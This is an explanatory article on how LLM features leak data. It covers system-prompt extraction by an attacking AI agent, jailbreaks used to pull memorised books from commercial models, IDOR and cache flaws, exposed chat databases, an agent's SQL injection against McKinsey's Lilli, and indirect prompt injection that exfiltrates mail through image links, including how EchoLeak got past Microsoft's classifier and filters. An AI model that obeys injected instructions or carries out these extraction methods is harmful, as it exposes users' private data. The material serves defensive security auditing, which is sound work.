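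Every model received the same short system prompt, which contained a random 16-character code and an instruction never to reveal it in any form, including through translation, riddles or games. An AI agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash carried out the attacks, with a researcher steering it. The agent's messages went through a local server that replaced the code with a placeholder in every reply. The agent could therefore see that an attack had worked without seeing the code itself, so it could not introduce the code into later conversations.

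The researchers counted a capture only when the exact code appeared in a reply. There are about 5 × 10²⁸ possible codes of that length, so a model had almost no chance of guessing the right one. This rule also avoided the grading problem that Nguyen and colleagues found in jailbreak tests, but it excluded partial, encoded and paraphrased leaks.

Of the 363 entries, 296 disclosed the code, 50 did not, and 17 turned out to be unreachable or unsuitable for text prompts. That is 82% of the catalogue, or 86% of the 346 entries that the agent could test. (The paper also gives a total of 300, which includes four models that came out after the freeze.)

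Most of the captures took little skill. Asking for a French translation of the instructions captured 116 models, although the prompt explicitly forbade disclosure through translation. Asking for a simpler English paraphrase captured another 67. These counts can't be used to rank the techniques, because the French request came first and each captured model was removed from the queue. The agent captured 59 more models in about five and a half hours without supervision.

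The remaining models were much harder to get the code from. While the researcher steered the agent through them, it held roughly 2,700 conversations by the paper's breakdown and captured the code in only one. The 50 models that never disclosed the code include GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, so some of the newest models seem to protect a secret better than most. But newer versions weren't always better, since GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 disclosed the code and GPT-5 had not. The researchers did not repeat the attempts systematically, so chance may explain some of these differences.

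Despite the paper's title, Zoppi Serpa and colleagues warn that they did not estimate a population rate. The catalogue is limited to what one service offered on one day, includes several versions of some models, and gives a little-used role-play model the same weight as a popular assistant. A capture also does not measure how often a model discloses the code, since a model that disclosed it once after many refusals counts the same as one that disclosed it immediately.

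The study also tested models on their own, without the rest of a product. In a real feature, a filter that searched replies for the exact code would have blocked all 296 captures, because each contained it, but the attacker could then have asked for the code in another form, such as backwards. The code also had no stated meaning, and a model might guard a string more carefully if the prompt called it a customer's card number. The researchers left that question for later work.

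These limits matter less to a developer deciding where to store a password, because a single disclosure compromises it and most of the models disclosed the code at least once.

A 2025 study by Ogundoyin and colleagues, cited by Zoppi Serpa and colleagues, found that 92.2% of 14,904 custom GPTs were vulnerable to system prompt extraction. Custom GPTs are chatbots that people build on ChatGPT by adding their own instructions.

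### Should a system prompt be secret?

Developers differ on whether to keep system prompts secret. The coding assistants Gemini CLI and Codex CLI are open source, so anyone can find their prompts in the code. The companies behind Cursor, Perplexity and Copilot CLI keep theirs private.

*Just Ask* (2026) ran an automated extraction agent against all five of these products and scored each result by how close its meaning was to that of the real prompt. The agent averaged 0.703, while three earlier attacks averaged between 0.420 and 0.606. A score of 0.7 doesn't mean that the agent recovered 70% of the words. On Gemini CLI, where the source code was available for comparison, the agent reached 0.872. The scores for the closed products are harder to trust because there is no official text to compare the results with.

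Full recovery of a long prompt is probably harder than the Nevan result might suggest. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) notes that earlier attacks treated a system prompt as simple text, whereas current products may use something closer to a program, with branching logic and tool definitions. An existing attack did worse as prompts became longer and more structured, and as the service showed less of the model's output. However, a long prompt does little to protect a password, because the attacker needs only the line that contains it.

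A company may reasonably want to keep its system prompt confidential. It may have spent months refining the wording and not want to give it to a competitor. The text can also help an attacker plan a bypass. For example, the prompts that the *Just Ask* agent extracted included rules against jailbreaks and the scope of content filters.

OWASP advises developers to assume that hidden context is discoverable and to keep credentials, tokens and other secrets out of it, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. A system prompt may already be public without its owner's knowledge. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues point to public repositories where outsiders have collected the prompts of more than 30 AI products, including Cursor's.

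An owner can follow OWASP's advice and still keep a prompt private, as long as they design the feature as if everyone had read it. An auditor can check this by asking what the owner would have to change before publishing the prompt. If the owner would have to remove a password or start enforcing a refund limit on the server, the auditor has found a flaw, even if no attack has extracted the prompt.

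### Text memorised in the weights

Training raises the probability that a model assigns to text like its training data. The model mostly learns general patterns, such as how a returns policy usually reads, but it also learns some specific passages. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, describe memorisation as a model assigning unusually high probability to a specific training sequence. Extraction is getting the model to reproduce that sequence by prompting it. A model may have memorised a passage that no practical number of prompts would extract.

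The probability of generating a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it:

P(passage) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_ℓ

A model has a substantial chance of reproducing a long passage word for word only if the probability of each correct token is close to 100%. At 98% per token, it will generate a particular run of 50 tokens (about 38 words) in 36% of attempts. At 80%, it will do so about once in 70,000 attempts.

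*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) provides a real example. Given the preceding text, the model Llama 1 30B completes the "careless people" quotation from *The Great Gatsby* word for word with a probability of about 35.2%. With *p* = 0.352, the repeated-attempts formula gives the chance of seeing the quotation at least once in *n* attempts:

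1 − (1 − 0.352)^*n*

The chance of at least one successful extraction is 58% after two attempts, 89% after five and nearly 99% after ten. The formula suits this case better than it suits most attacks, because the prompt, target and randomness setting stay the same and each attempt is independent. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) introduced this way of measuring extraction.

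A tester can also rearrange the formula to find how many attempts a given level of confidence requires, as *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does. For a target probability *q*:

*n* ≥ log(1 − *q*) / log(1 − *p*)

Seven attempts give a 95% chance of seeing the Gatsby quotation. Cooper and colleagues calculate that a sequence with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for the same chance. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

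They therefore call a sequence extractably memorised only if its probability is too high for general predictability to explain and a fixed procedure is almost certain to generate it within a realistic number of queries. For Llama 3.1 70B and *The Da Vinci Code*, they found evidence that the model had memorised 68.5% of the book, but only 12.3% was extractable word for word with 95% probability within 100,000 queries. The larger figure is relevant to a dispute about what the model contains, while the smaller one is more useful to an owner who wants to know what users might receive.

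The first condition protects against false alarms. Cooper and colleagues gave the model OLMo 2 32B the beginnings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after its training ended. It completed the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the later ones, which it could not have memorised. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation was therefore just predictable text. With 50 tokens the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, so a long match is much better evidence of memorisation.

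Auditors can easily mistake personal data that a model has guessed for data it has memorised. If everyone at a company has an email address in the form firstname.lastname, a model can produce an employee's correct address without having seen it. Before reporting the address as memorised, a tester should try the same prompt with the names of people who joined the company after the model's training ended. If the model gets their addresses right just as often, it is guessing from the pattern.

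### Extraction from commercial models

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues extracted training data from ChatGPT 3.5 with a jailbreak that asked it to repeat one word forever. They didn't have OpenAI's training data, so they counted output as training data only if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched a large collection of text the model had probably trained on. According to *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), the longest exact passage was slightly over 4,000 characters. The result is now mainly of historical interest, but it showed that training a model to behave as a chatbot did not erase what it had memorised.

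Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract much longer texts from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model part of a book's opening and asked it to continue word for word. When a model refused, they sent up to 10,000 versions of the instruction, each with small random changes, until one worked. If the model then reproduced enough of the opening, they kept asking it to continue, without supplying any more of the book.

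The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The results include only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly.

| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
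| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Each row is a single run with settings that the researchers had tuned for that model, and they warn against using the results to rank the models. They mostly chose books that another model was known to have memorised, but most of their experiments with in-copyright books still recovered 10% or less. As a control, they used a novel published in July 2025, after all four models were trained, and no model could continue it.

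GPT-4.1's low figure does not show that it had memorised little, because the model refused to continue after the first chapter, and a refusal limits the output without changing the weights. Ahmed and colleagues noticed that it sometimes refused a request and later accepted the identical one. The other companies' safeguards also had gaps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped refusing when the researchers limited each reply to 250 tokens instead of 1,000. Checking each short reply separately can miss the extraction of a whole book over hundreds of replies.

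All four models are now old, so the experiment doesn't show how current models would respond. The procedure still worked on some of the systems when the researchers checked in December 2025, three months after notifying the companies.

### When memorisation matters to one feature

For most features, leakage of general training data is mainly the model provider's problem. The furniture shop didn't choose the data, and an attacker who wants it can query the same model elsewhere, probably with fewer restrictions. An auditor might still tell the shop that its assistant can reproduce copyrighted text, but this doesn't expose its customers' private data.

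The shop takes on this risk itself if it fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on the shop's own examples. If those examples are old support conversations, the weights may encode customers' names, addresses and complaints. A document search can check whether Maria may see a record before adding it to the window, but the shop can't do this for a record in the weights, which are the same for every user. Deleting a customer from the database also won't remove their data from the model.

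This can happen even when the feature has no reason to output personal data. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) examines cases in which personal details appear only in the training inputs and are irrelevant to the task. For example, the shop might fine-tune a model to label complaints as damage, delivery or refunds. The model only needs to output one of those labels, but it can still memorise the names and addresses in the complaints.

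The book experiments are a poor guide to how much of this data a model would reveal. A famous novel may appear in training data many times, in full and in quotation, while a customer's phone number might appear once. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) describes a more relevant test. The researchers fine-tuned two small models on emails containing phone numbers, varying how many times each email was repeated. They then prompted the models with the text before each number and counted a success only when a model reproduced every digit. The owner of a fine-tuned feature could run the same test with invented records before release. Duplicates deserve particular attention because support systems often copy the whole conversation into every reply, so a number a customer gave once may occur ten times in the training set.

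Fine-tuning may also expose data that the shop never supplied. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites 2024 work by Chen and colleagues in which access to a fine-tuning service increased the leakage of personal data that a model had memorised in its original training. The attacker needs permission to fine-tune the model, which a shop's customers wouldn't normally have, but users of a platform that lets people train their own assistants would.

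Training data can reveal sensitive information even if the model never reproduces it. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data, for example by comparing the model's predictions on that record with its predictions on similar ones. Learning that Maria's complaint was used to train the furniture assistant reveals little more than that she bought a lamp. But if a debt-advice charity had fine-tuned its assistant on clients' cases, learning that Maria's case was among them would reveal that she had asked for help with debt.

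## Access to other users' conversations and documents

An LLM feature can give one customer another customer's data even if the model never memorised it, because the feature stores past conversations, uploaded files and account records. The server may return a conversation to anyone who supplies its ID, or the document search may include files the user has no right to open. A cache may return one user's data to another, or the database behind the feature may be open to anyone on the internet.

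### Conversations behind a number

When a user requests an old conversation, the server has to check that it belongs to that user's account. Without this check, the user can change the conversation number in the browser's request from 80412 to 80411 and read a stranger's chat. Testers call this flaw an insecure direct object reference (IDOR), and OWASP now calls it broken object-level authorisation. A login page doesn't prevent it, because signing in identifies the user but doesn't establish which records are theirs.

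This flaw exposed McHire, the recruitment site that 90% of McDonald's franchisees use. Applicants chat with a bot named Olivia, made by Paradox.ai. Security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry tested the site for a few hours in June 2025, as they describe in *Would you like an IDOR with that* (ian.sh). They tried prompt injection on Olivia, but it failed, possibly because the bot could only choose from preset replies. They then found a login link for Paradox.ai staff and entered 123456 as both username and password, which made them administrators of a test restaurant. According to Claremont Graduate University's *IDOR Case Study* (2025), Paradox.ai had abandoned the account in 2019.

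The password alone gave the researchers little, since the test restaurant's only employees were Paradox.ai's own staff. But a request that fetched an applicant's details by number didn't check whether the record belonged to the person requesting it. The number for the researchers' own test application was about 64,185,742. When they lowered it, the server returned a real applicant's name, contact details, and a token that would let them sign in as that person and read the raw chat.

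The widely reported figure of 64 million applicants probably comes from that counter. It counts the records an attacker could have requested, and the number of people may be lower because some will have applied more than once. Carroll and Curry viewed very few of the records. Inside Telecom's *Ian Caroll Exposes McDonald's AI Hiring Tool's Data Breach* mentions at least five real applicants. Paradox.ai said nobody else had accessed the data, according to Particle.news' *McDonald's Secures AI Hiring Chatbot After 64 Million Records Exposed*. Krebs on Security (2025) reported other breaches involving the company's employees in Vietnam, but these don't show that anyone else used the McHire flaw. The password stopped working within two hours of the researchers' report, and Paradox.ai confirmed the next day that it had resolved both issues.

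A developer might try to repair such a flaw by replacing the counter with long random identifiers. With 128 random bits and 64 million records, only about one guess in 5 × 10³⁰ would find a record. This makes guessing impractical, but an identifier can leak through a log, a browser history or another part of the site, so the server still needs to check that the requester owns the record.

Shared chat links deliberately omit that check so that anyone with the link can read the conversation. In July 2026, people found large numbers of shared Claude conversations through search engines. Clarke reports in *Claude AI users' chats found to be publicly available online* that one contained the key to a cryptocurrency wallet. Anthropic replied that nobody could guess the links and that search engines had found only those that people had posted publicly. That is plausible, but someone who posts a link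 for a small group may not expect a search engine to list it.

Meta's Muse assistant put each shared conversation's title into the link's domain name, which then appeared in public records of domain names, making the links much easier to find. Researchers at the security firm Claroc used those records to find 6,800 shared chats, including a small-business loan application and a bank fraud alert. Engadget's *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed* reports that Meta paused the feature. Random domain names would have hidden the titles, but the records would still have listed the links.

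### Documents the search should have left out

Suppose the furniture shop also gives its staff an assistant that uses company documents to answer questions. Priya works in human resources (HR) and Tom drives a delivery van. The assistant's search scores each document from 0 to 1 for how closely it matches a question, and passes the two highest-scoring ones to the model. Tom asks what is happening with pay this year.

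| Document | Who may open it | Match with Tom's question |
|---|---|---|
| Planned pay cuts for drivers | HR | 0.91 |
| Salary list | HR | 0.88 |
| Overtime rates | All staff | 0.80 |
| Staff discount | All staff | 0.52 |
| Returns procedure | All staff | 0.11 |

If the system doesn't check permissions, the two HR documents enter the context window and the assistant's answer reveals the pay cuts to Tom. This happens without an attack, because the model answers his reasonable question from the text it received.

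The developer could add a permission check at any of three points.

| Where the check happens | What the model receives | What Tom learns |
|---|---|---|
| Before search | Overtime rates, staff discount | Overtime rates |
| After search, before the model runs | Nothing | That documents he can't open match his question |
| After generation | Pay cuts, salary list | Whatever the output filter fails to recognise |

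Filtering documents by the user's permissions before the search works best. The search then considers only the three documents Tom may open, so his results are the same whether or not the pay cuts document exists. Priya can ask the same question and get both HR documents.

Filtering after search keeps the confidential text away from the model, but Tom gets no answer even though the overtime rates would have helped him. This search always picks two documents, however poor the match, so an empty result also shows that both were files Tom can't open. By asking about redundancies, then about redundancies in the warehouse, he could work out roughly what those files cover. The developer can fix both problems by taking the next-best results until there are two that Tom can open. Tom then gets the same documents as he would with filtering before search, although the extra work may slow the reply.

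Filtering a model's response after generation can still leak information from restricted documents. An output filter can look for names and figures from the salary list, but it will miss a statement that drivers should expect to earn less from April, which contains neither. Removing the citation to an HR document leaves the answer in place. The filter also runs too late to stop anything the model has already sent to a tool. Telling the model in the system prompt to keep HR documents from drivers is no safer. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise assuming that a model will reveal any private information in its input, which rules out both designs.

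Even a check in the right place fails if it uses the wrong identity. The assistant often reads the index through its own account, which can open everything, so the developer has to pass on the identity of the person asking. Kroll found this to be a common source of errors in features that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools and data, because the protocol left authentication and authorisation to developers. The server should take Tom's identity from his session. If the model instead enters the employee's name in the search tool, Tom may get Priya's access just by claiming to be her.

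Permissions can also be out of date. Many indexes keep a copy of each document's permissions, because checking thousands of files in the document system for every question would be slow. Suppose Priya moves from HR to marketing on Monday. The document system removes her access immediately, but the index updates only on Sundays, so the assistant will keep showing HR documents to her until then. A salary list deleted on Monday may also stay in the index until Sunday.

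A developer can avoid most of this exposure by checking permissions twice. The search first filters by the stored permissions, then checks the few best results against the live document system before any text reaches the model. An outdated index can then hide a newly shared file for a few days, but it can't reveal one the user is no longer allowed to open.

No permission check protects files that people have already shared too widely. For example, a manager may have given all staff access to the salary list so that one colleague could open it, and nobody else opened it because they didn't know it existed. If the assistant now retrieves the list to answer another employee's question, it has applied the permissions correctly. An auditor should still report the exposure, although the repair belongs in the document system. Before launch, the owner can list every file open to all staff and search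 those files for salaries, medical notes and passwords.

### Caches that mix up users

In March 2023, a caching fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces the fault to an open-source library that connected the company's servers to a cache of user information. A cache stores recent results so that a system doesn't have to fetch or calculate them again.

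The servers shared a pool of connections to the cache. Each connection worked like two queues, with requests going into one and answers coming out of the other in the same order. Suppose Ana requests her chat history, and the server cancels the request after sending it but before collecting the answer. The connection returns to the pool with Ana's answer still waiting, and Ben's request, which uses the connection next, receives her data. This usually caused an error, but if the data matched the type Ben had requested, he would see Ana's history.

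A server change on 20 March sharply increased the number of cancelled requests. Besides chat titles, the bug may have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. These included names, addresses and the last four digits of credit cards, but not full card numbers. OpenAI believed very few people's details had reached someone else, since another subscriber had to open a particular page or a misdirected email to see them.

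The language model did not cause this bug. OpenAI patched the library and added a check that cached data belongs to the user requesting it. The check is the more general fix because it would also catch mix-ups with other causes. A tester switching between two accounts would probably have missed the original bug, because triggering it required cancelling a request at a specific moment.

Model providers also cache the intermediate results that a model calculates for each token in a prompt. These results depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the server can reuse them when a later prompt begins with the same text. The reply then starts sooner but is otherwise unchanged. If a provider shares this cache among all its customers, a fast reply can show that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

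In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) describe testing 17 providers in September and October 2024 to see whether one user's cached prompts could speed up replies to another user. A victim account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and an attacker account sent one with the same first 95% and a different ending. They measured how long the first token of the attacker's reply took to arrive and compared it with the time for new random prompts, collecting 250 timings of each kind.

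Their statistical test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, looks for the largest gap between the two sets of timings:

*D* = max over *t* of [ *F*_repeat(*t*) − *F*_new(*t*) ]

*F*(*t*) is the share of replies that started within *t* seconds. If 80% of replies to repeated prompts started within 0.3 seconds and only 10% of replies to new ones did, the gap at that point would be 0.7. Without caching, any gap would be due to chance. The researchers required a gap that would occur by chance in fewer than one in 100 million tests. With 250 timings in each set, the probability of a gap of at least *D* is approximately e^(−250*D*²), so a gap of about 0.27 is enough.

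They found caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all customers.

| Widest sharing detected | Providers |
|---|---|
| Among all customers | Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks AI, Lepton AI, OpenAI, Perplexity, Replicate |
| Within one organisation | Anthropic |
| No caching detected | Amazon Bedrock, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Groq, Hyperbolic, Mistral, OctoAI, Together AI |

The results apply to particular models. At OpenAI and Azure, the shared cache belonged to an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for search. OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o mini shared its cache only within an organisation, as the company's documentation said. The timing test missed DeepSeek's cache, but the researchers used other information in the replies to confirm that each user's cache was separate.

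The leak revealed only one fact about timing, so an attacker had to guess the beginning of a prompt and then test the guess. Gu and colleagues tried to recover unknown prompts one token at a time but could not do it in practice. A single wrong token breaks the match, and they couldn't reliably detect one additional correct token. Repeating the measurement doesn't help, because the attacker's first attempt puts the guess into the cache. The researchers thought an attack might be easier against a known template with a space for personal details, such as a form that always begins with the same instructions. The result is not evidence that customers could see each other's prompts.

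The researchers reported their findings to the providers in October 2024 and waited more than 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI stopped sharing the embedding model's cache. The table therefore describes these services as they were in 2024.

Gu and colleagues recommend a separate cache for each user. But when a company builds a product on another company's model, the model provider may count the whole company as one user. The furniture shop's customers all reach the model through the shop's account, so Maria would still share a cache with the other customers. The risk is probably small, because the timing differences disappeared as the matching text became short, and most customers' messages are short.

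A cache of complete replies would be much more dangerous. Some applications save money by storing an answer and reusing it when someone asks a similar question. A customer who asks where her order is might receive the answer written for another customer, including his address. To prevent this, the developer has to keep a separate cache for each account or store only answers that contain no personal information. A tester could find this fault, unlike the other cache faults described here, by asking the same question from two accounts.

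### Chat databases left open

An attacker who can read the database behind a feature can bypass the feature itself. In February 2026, an AI agent built by the security start-up CodeWall attacked Lilli, the assistant that McKinsey's consultants use for research and client work. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that the agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints (the addresses at which a server accepts requests), 22 of which required no login.

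One of these endpoints saved users' searches in the database. Its developers had used parameterised queries to protect the values people entered but inserted the field names directly into the SQL command. The agent put its own SQL in the field names and used the database's error messages to refine it. After 15 rounds it began to receive live data. It then combined the SQL injection with a missing ownership check to read individual employees' search histories.

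CodeWall reports that the agent could reach 46.5 million chat messages, 57,000 user accounts and 3.68 million pieces of text from the retrieval index. An index holds copies of documents, so someone who reads it directly bypasses any permission filter in the search. CodeWall also lists 728,000 files, but Choda (2026), in *McKinsey AI Platform Hack 2026*, specifies that the database held metadata for those files, such as their names.

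Outsiders can't verify these totals. CodeWall didn't publish the exact requests, as D'Angelo notes in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*. A database can count its rows without displaying them, so the agent could have learned there were 46.5 million messages after reading only a few. McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms the vulnerability and says the firm fixed it within hours. An outside forensics firm helped with the investigation, which found no evidence that the researcher or anyone else had accessed client data.

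Both accounts could be true, since an employee's search history isn't necessarily client data. Each company also had something to gain from its version, as CodeWall was looking for customers and McKinsey was trying to reassure its clients. The safest reading is that the flaw was real and serious, that the agent read some employee data, and that nobody has shown that client information was stolen.

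The agent could also write to the database, which held Lilli's system prompts. CodeWall says an attacker could have removed the assistant's restrictions with a single command, but it doesn't claim to have changed anything. D'Angelo similarly argues that someone who can edit the retrieval settings can change which documents the model receives, and therefore its answers, without tricking the model.

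Chat & Ask AI is an app that passes users' messages to models from several companies. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*, a researcher called Harry could access 300 million messages from more than 25 million of its users. He extracted a sample of a million messages and 60,000 users. Some of the exposed chats were about suicide. Taking a sample that large was itself a serious intrusion, and he needed far less to prove the flaw.

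The app stored its data in Firebase, a Google service that lets developers set rules for who can read each record. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) explains that a common mistake is to leave these rules set to public. 404 Media describes a slightly different fault, in which anyone could easily become an "authenticated" user and gain access. In either case, the rules did not limit each user to their own records. The developer, Codeway, fixed its apps within hours.

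Chat companies and their clients also keep recordings and files that may be more revealing than the chats. *Department stores and online retailers exposed in AI chatbot logs* (Fowler, 2026) reports finding three databases without passwords that held 3.7 million records. All the records Fowler checked referred to Sears Home Services, an American repair business. According to SC Media, the databases included nearly 1.4 million audio recordings of calls but only about 54,000 complete chat logs. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* calls this a familiar security failure made worse by logging every interaction.

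Customers who use a company's chatbot may not know that another company stores their conversations. 302.ai, a Hong Kong service that gives businesses access to many AI models, left 17.6 million files in open storage. Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* reports that the files included support chats from a sex doll manufacturer's bot.

Cybernews' *Eilik AI robot exposes over 8 million private chats* reports that the researcher Sammy Azdoufal found about 8.3 million stored conversations from the Eilik companion robot, and cloud systems that lacked basic login checks. He also found evidence that hackers had already compromised one of the manufacturer's servers. This evidence makes it more plausible that someone stole the conversations, but doesn't prove it.

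| Case | Records reachable | Viewed or copied by the finders | Known to be stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| McHire, 2025 | Over 64 million applicant records | Records of at least five real applicants | None |
| Lilli, 2026 | 46.5 million messages, by CodeWall's count | Some employees' search histories, number not given | None |
| Chat & Ask AI, 2026 | 300 million messages | A million messages copied | None reported |
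| Sears Home Services, 2026 | 3.7 million records | A limited sample | None reported |
| 302.ai, 2026 | 17.6 million files, including over 144,000 chat logs | Some chat logs, number not given | None |
| Eilik, 2026 | About 8.3 million conversations | Number not given | None shown, despite the compromised server |

The last column offers little reassurance, because an owner can rule out theft only with complete access records covering the whole period of exposure, and a company that forgot to set a password may not have kept them. TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* reports that the 302.ai files stayed open for about a month after Cybernews found them. It is unknown how long they had been open before that or whether anyone copied them.

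Two scans suggest that these mistakes are common. Malwarebytes reports that Harry found the Firebase fault in 103 of 200 iOS apps, but doesn't explain how he chose them. The German security firm Crissy Field ran a larger scan of apps built with Lovable, a tool that writes software from plain-language requests. Cybernews' *Apps built on Lovable AI expose passport details and 200,000 chat messages* reports that 24,664 of the 34,545 apps using one database service (71%) returned records without a login. Some of those records may have been public on purpose, such as a shop's product list. Email addresses were readable on 7,403 sites (about 21%), which better indicates how many exposed personal data. Many of these apps had no chatbot, so the scan is evidence about hurried software development rather than LLM features in particular.

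### What testing only the prompts would miss

The model played no part in exposing the records in McHire, Lilli or the open databases. Carroll and Curry tried to attack McHire's chatbot, Olivia, through its prompts and failed. If they had tested only the chatbot, they could have truthfully reported that it disclosed nothing, even though any applicant's details could be retrieved from the server.

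Of the faults in this section, testers are most likely to find retrieval faults by chatting with the model. The model reveals the data, but only because the search supplied it. Testers should still ask to see which documents entered the context window, because the model may politely refuse even when Tom's question has retrieved the salary list, and a reworded question might get a different answer.

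Asking the model does not establish whether the data is safe. When Azdoufal asked the Eilik robot whether its conversations were confidential, it replied that it would keep his secrets, though millions of conversations were exposed. A model normally has no information about who can read the database, so it can give the same reassurance when the database is open.

An audit of a feature that stores personal data therefore needs to cover the requests behind the chat window, staff logins, storage rules, the retrieval index and the logs. A standard scanner isn't enough. CodeWall says that McKinsey's scanners and a widely used free one both missed the flaw in Lilli, and a scanner may be unable to determine which customer should own a record. Owners can reasonably leave all this to their ordinary web security test if it includes the assistant's endpoints and storage. The risk is that web testers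 skip the chatbot because it is AI, while AI testers check only its replies.

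## Data sent out through links, images and tools

An attacker can also make the feature itself send data out, which security engineers call exfiltration. Permission checks offer little protection, because the feature fetches the data for a user who is entitled to it. The attacker only has to influence what the feature does with the data, usually through an indirect prompt injection.

### Three conditions

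Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about LLM security, calls the three conditions behind these attacks the "lethal trifecta". The feature reads content that an attacker can write, can access private data, and has an outbound channel, or a way to send data out.

Suppose Leila, an accountant, uses an email assistant that can search her mailbox and display formatted answers in her browser.

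1. An attacker emails Leila a question about an invoice. The email also contains instructions for the assistant, but no attachment or malware, so the spam filter lets it through.
2. The next morning, Leila asks the assistant which emails need a reply.
3. The assistant's server collects her unread emails, including the attacker's, and adds them to the context window.
4. The model follows the attacker's instructions and requests a search for bank details. The server confirms that the mailbox is Leila's and returns an email containing a client's account number.
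5. The model writes a normal summary and adds an image. The image's web address points to the attacker's server and includes the account number.
6. Leila's browser displays the summary and requests the image. The attacker's server logs the address of each request, so the attacker can read the account number in the log.

Every permission check worked correctly. Leila asked an ordinary question and didn't click on anything, and the only visible sign of the leak was a broken image below the summary. The attacker would not have obtained the account number if any one of the three conditions had been absent.

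| Condition removed | Example | What the attacker receives | What Leila gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's content | The assistant reads only internal emails | Nothing, unless a colleague forwards the attacker's email | Help with clients' emails |
| Private data | The assistant reads only the email she has open | At most, the text of their own email | Searching her mailbox |
| Outbound channel | Replies appear as plain text, and no tool can contact the outside world | Nothing, though the account number may appear on Leila's screen | Images, clickable links and automatic sending |

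An email assistant is of little use if it can't read outside emails or search the mailbox, so the outbound channel is often the most practical condition to remove.

An auditor should allow for the three conditions occurring in different conversations. Invicti points out that an injection saved in an assistant's long-term memory, or in the document store it searches, can affect every later conversation in which the assistant reads it. Leila's assistant could save the attacker's instructions on Monday and act on them on Friday, when she asks about something else.

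Blocking outbound data doesn't make a prompt injection harmless. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a marketing email contains instructions for an assistant to mark an urgent message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. No data leaves the mailbox, but the user may miss the deadline.

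### Images, links, tools and scripts

Images are a convenient way for an attacker to send data out because browsers normally load them without asking, and other programs that display generated text may do the same. An image's web address can hold a few hundred characters, which is enough for a password or a short summary of a document. According to Invicti, the 2026 OWASP entry on improper output handling now covers any display program that automatically loads outside content, as well as terminals and coding tools that act on control codes hidden in the text they display.

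A link can carry the same data in its address, but the data isn't sent until the user clicks the link. The attacker can choose the link's wording, so it may appear to lead to a document the user asked for.

Tool calls can send data out even if the feature displays only plain text. An email tool can send it in a message, and a calendar tool can invite an outside guest and put private text in the invitation. A tool that only reads web pages can also leak data by including it in the address it requests. An auditor listing a feature's outbound channels should therefore include every tool that contacts an outside server or writes somewhere an outsider can read.

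Scripts are more dangerous than the other channels. If a web page treats a model's reply as part of its own code, a script in the reply runs in the signed-in session of whoever views the page. The script can collect data that was never in the context window, or make changes in that person's name.

Websites can restrict images and scripts with a content security policy (CSP), which sets the domains a browser may load content from. If the policy for Leila's assistant had allowed images only from its own domain, her browser would have blocked the request to the attacker's server. Each of the three product flaws described next let data out through a domain that the policy allowed.

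### Leaks through approved domains

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Teams and other Office programs. The security firm Aim Labs found it in January 2025. An attacker only had to email an employee whose organisation used Copilot. This put the emails and files that Copilot could read for that employee at risk.

In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain how the attack got past three defences. Microsoft's classifier for detecting injections missed the email's instructions, which read like a request to its human recipient. Copilot's filter removed outside links from its replies but missed a less common way of writing them. The content security policy blocked images from unknown domains but allowed a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch content from any address. The employee's browser therefore contacted Teams, which passed the data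 to the attacker's server.

EchoLeak became known as a "zero-click" flaw, although the employee had to ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, before the public announcement in June. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild.

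Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to extract data from a production system. That claim seems too broad, because Willison describes EchoLeak as an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products. Their paper's title makes the narrower claim that EchoLeak was the first such attack to need no click, which is easier to defend.

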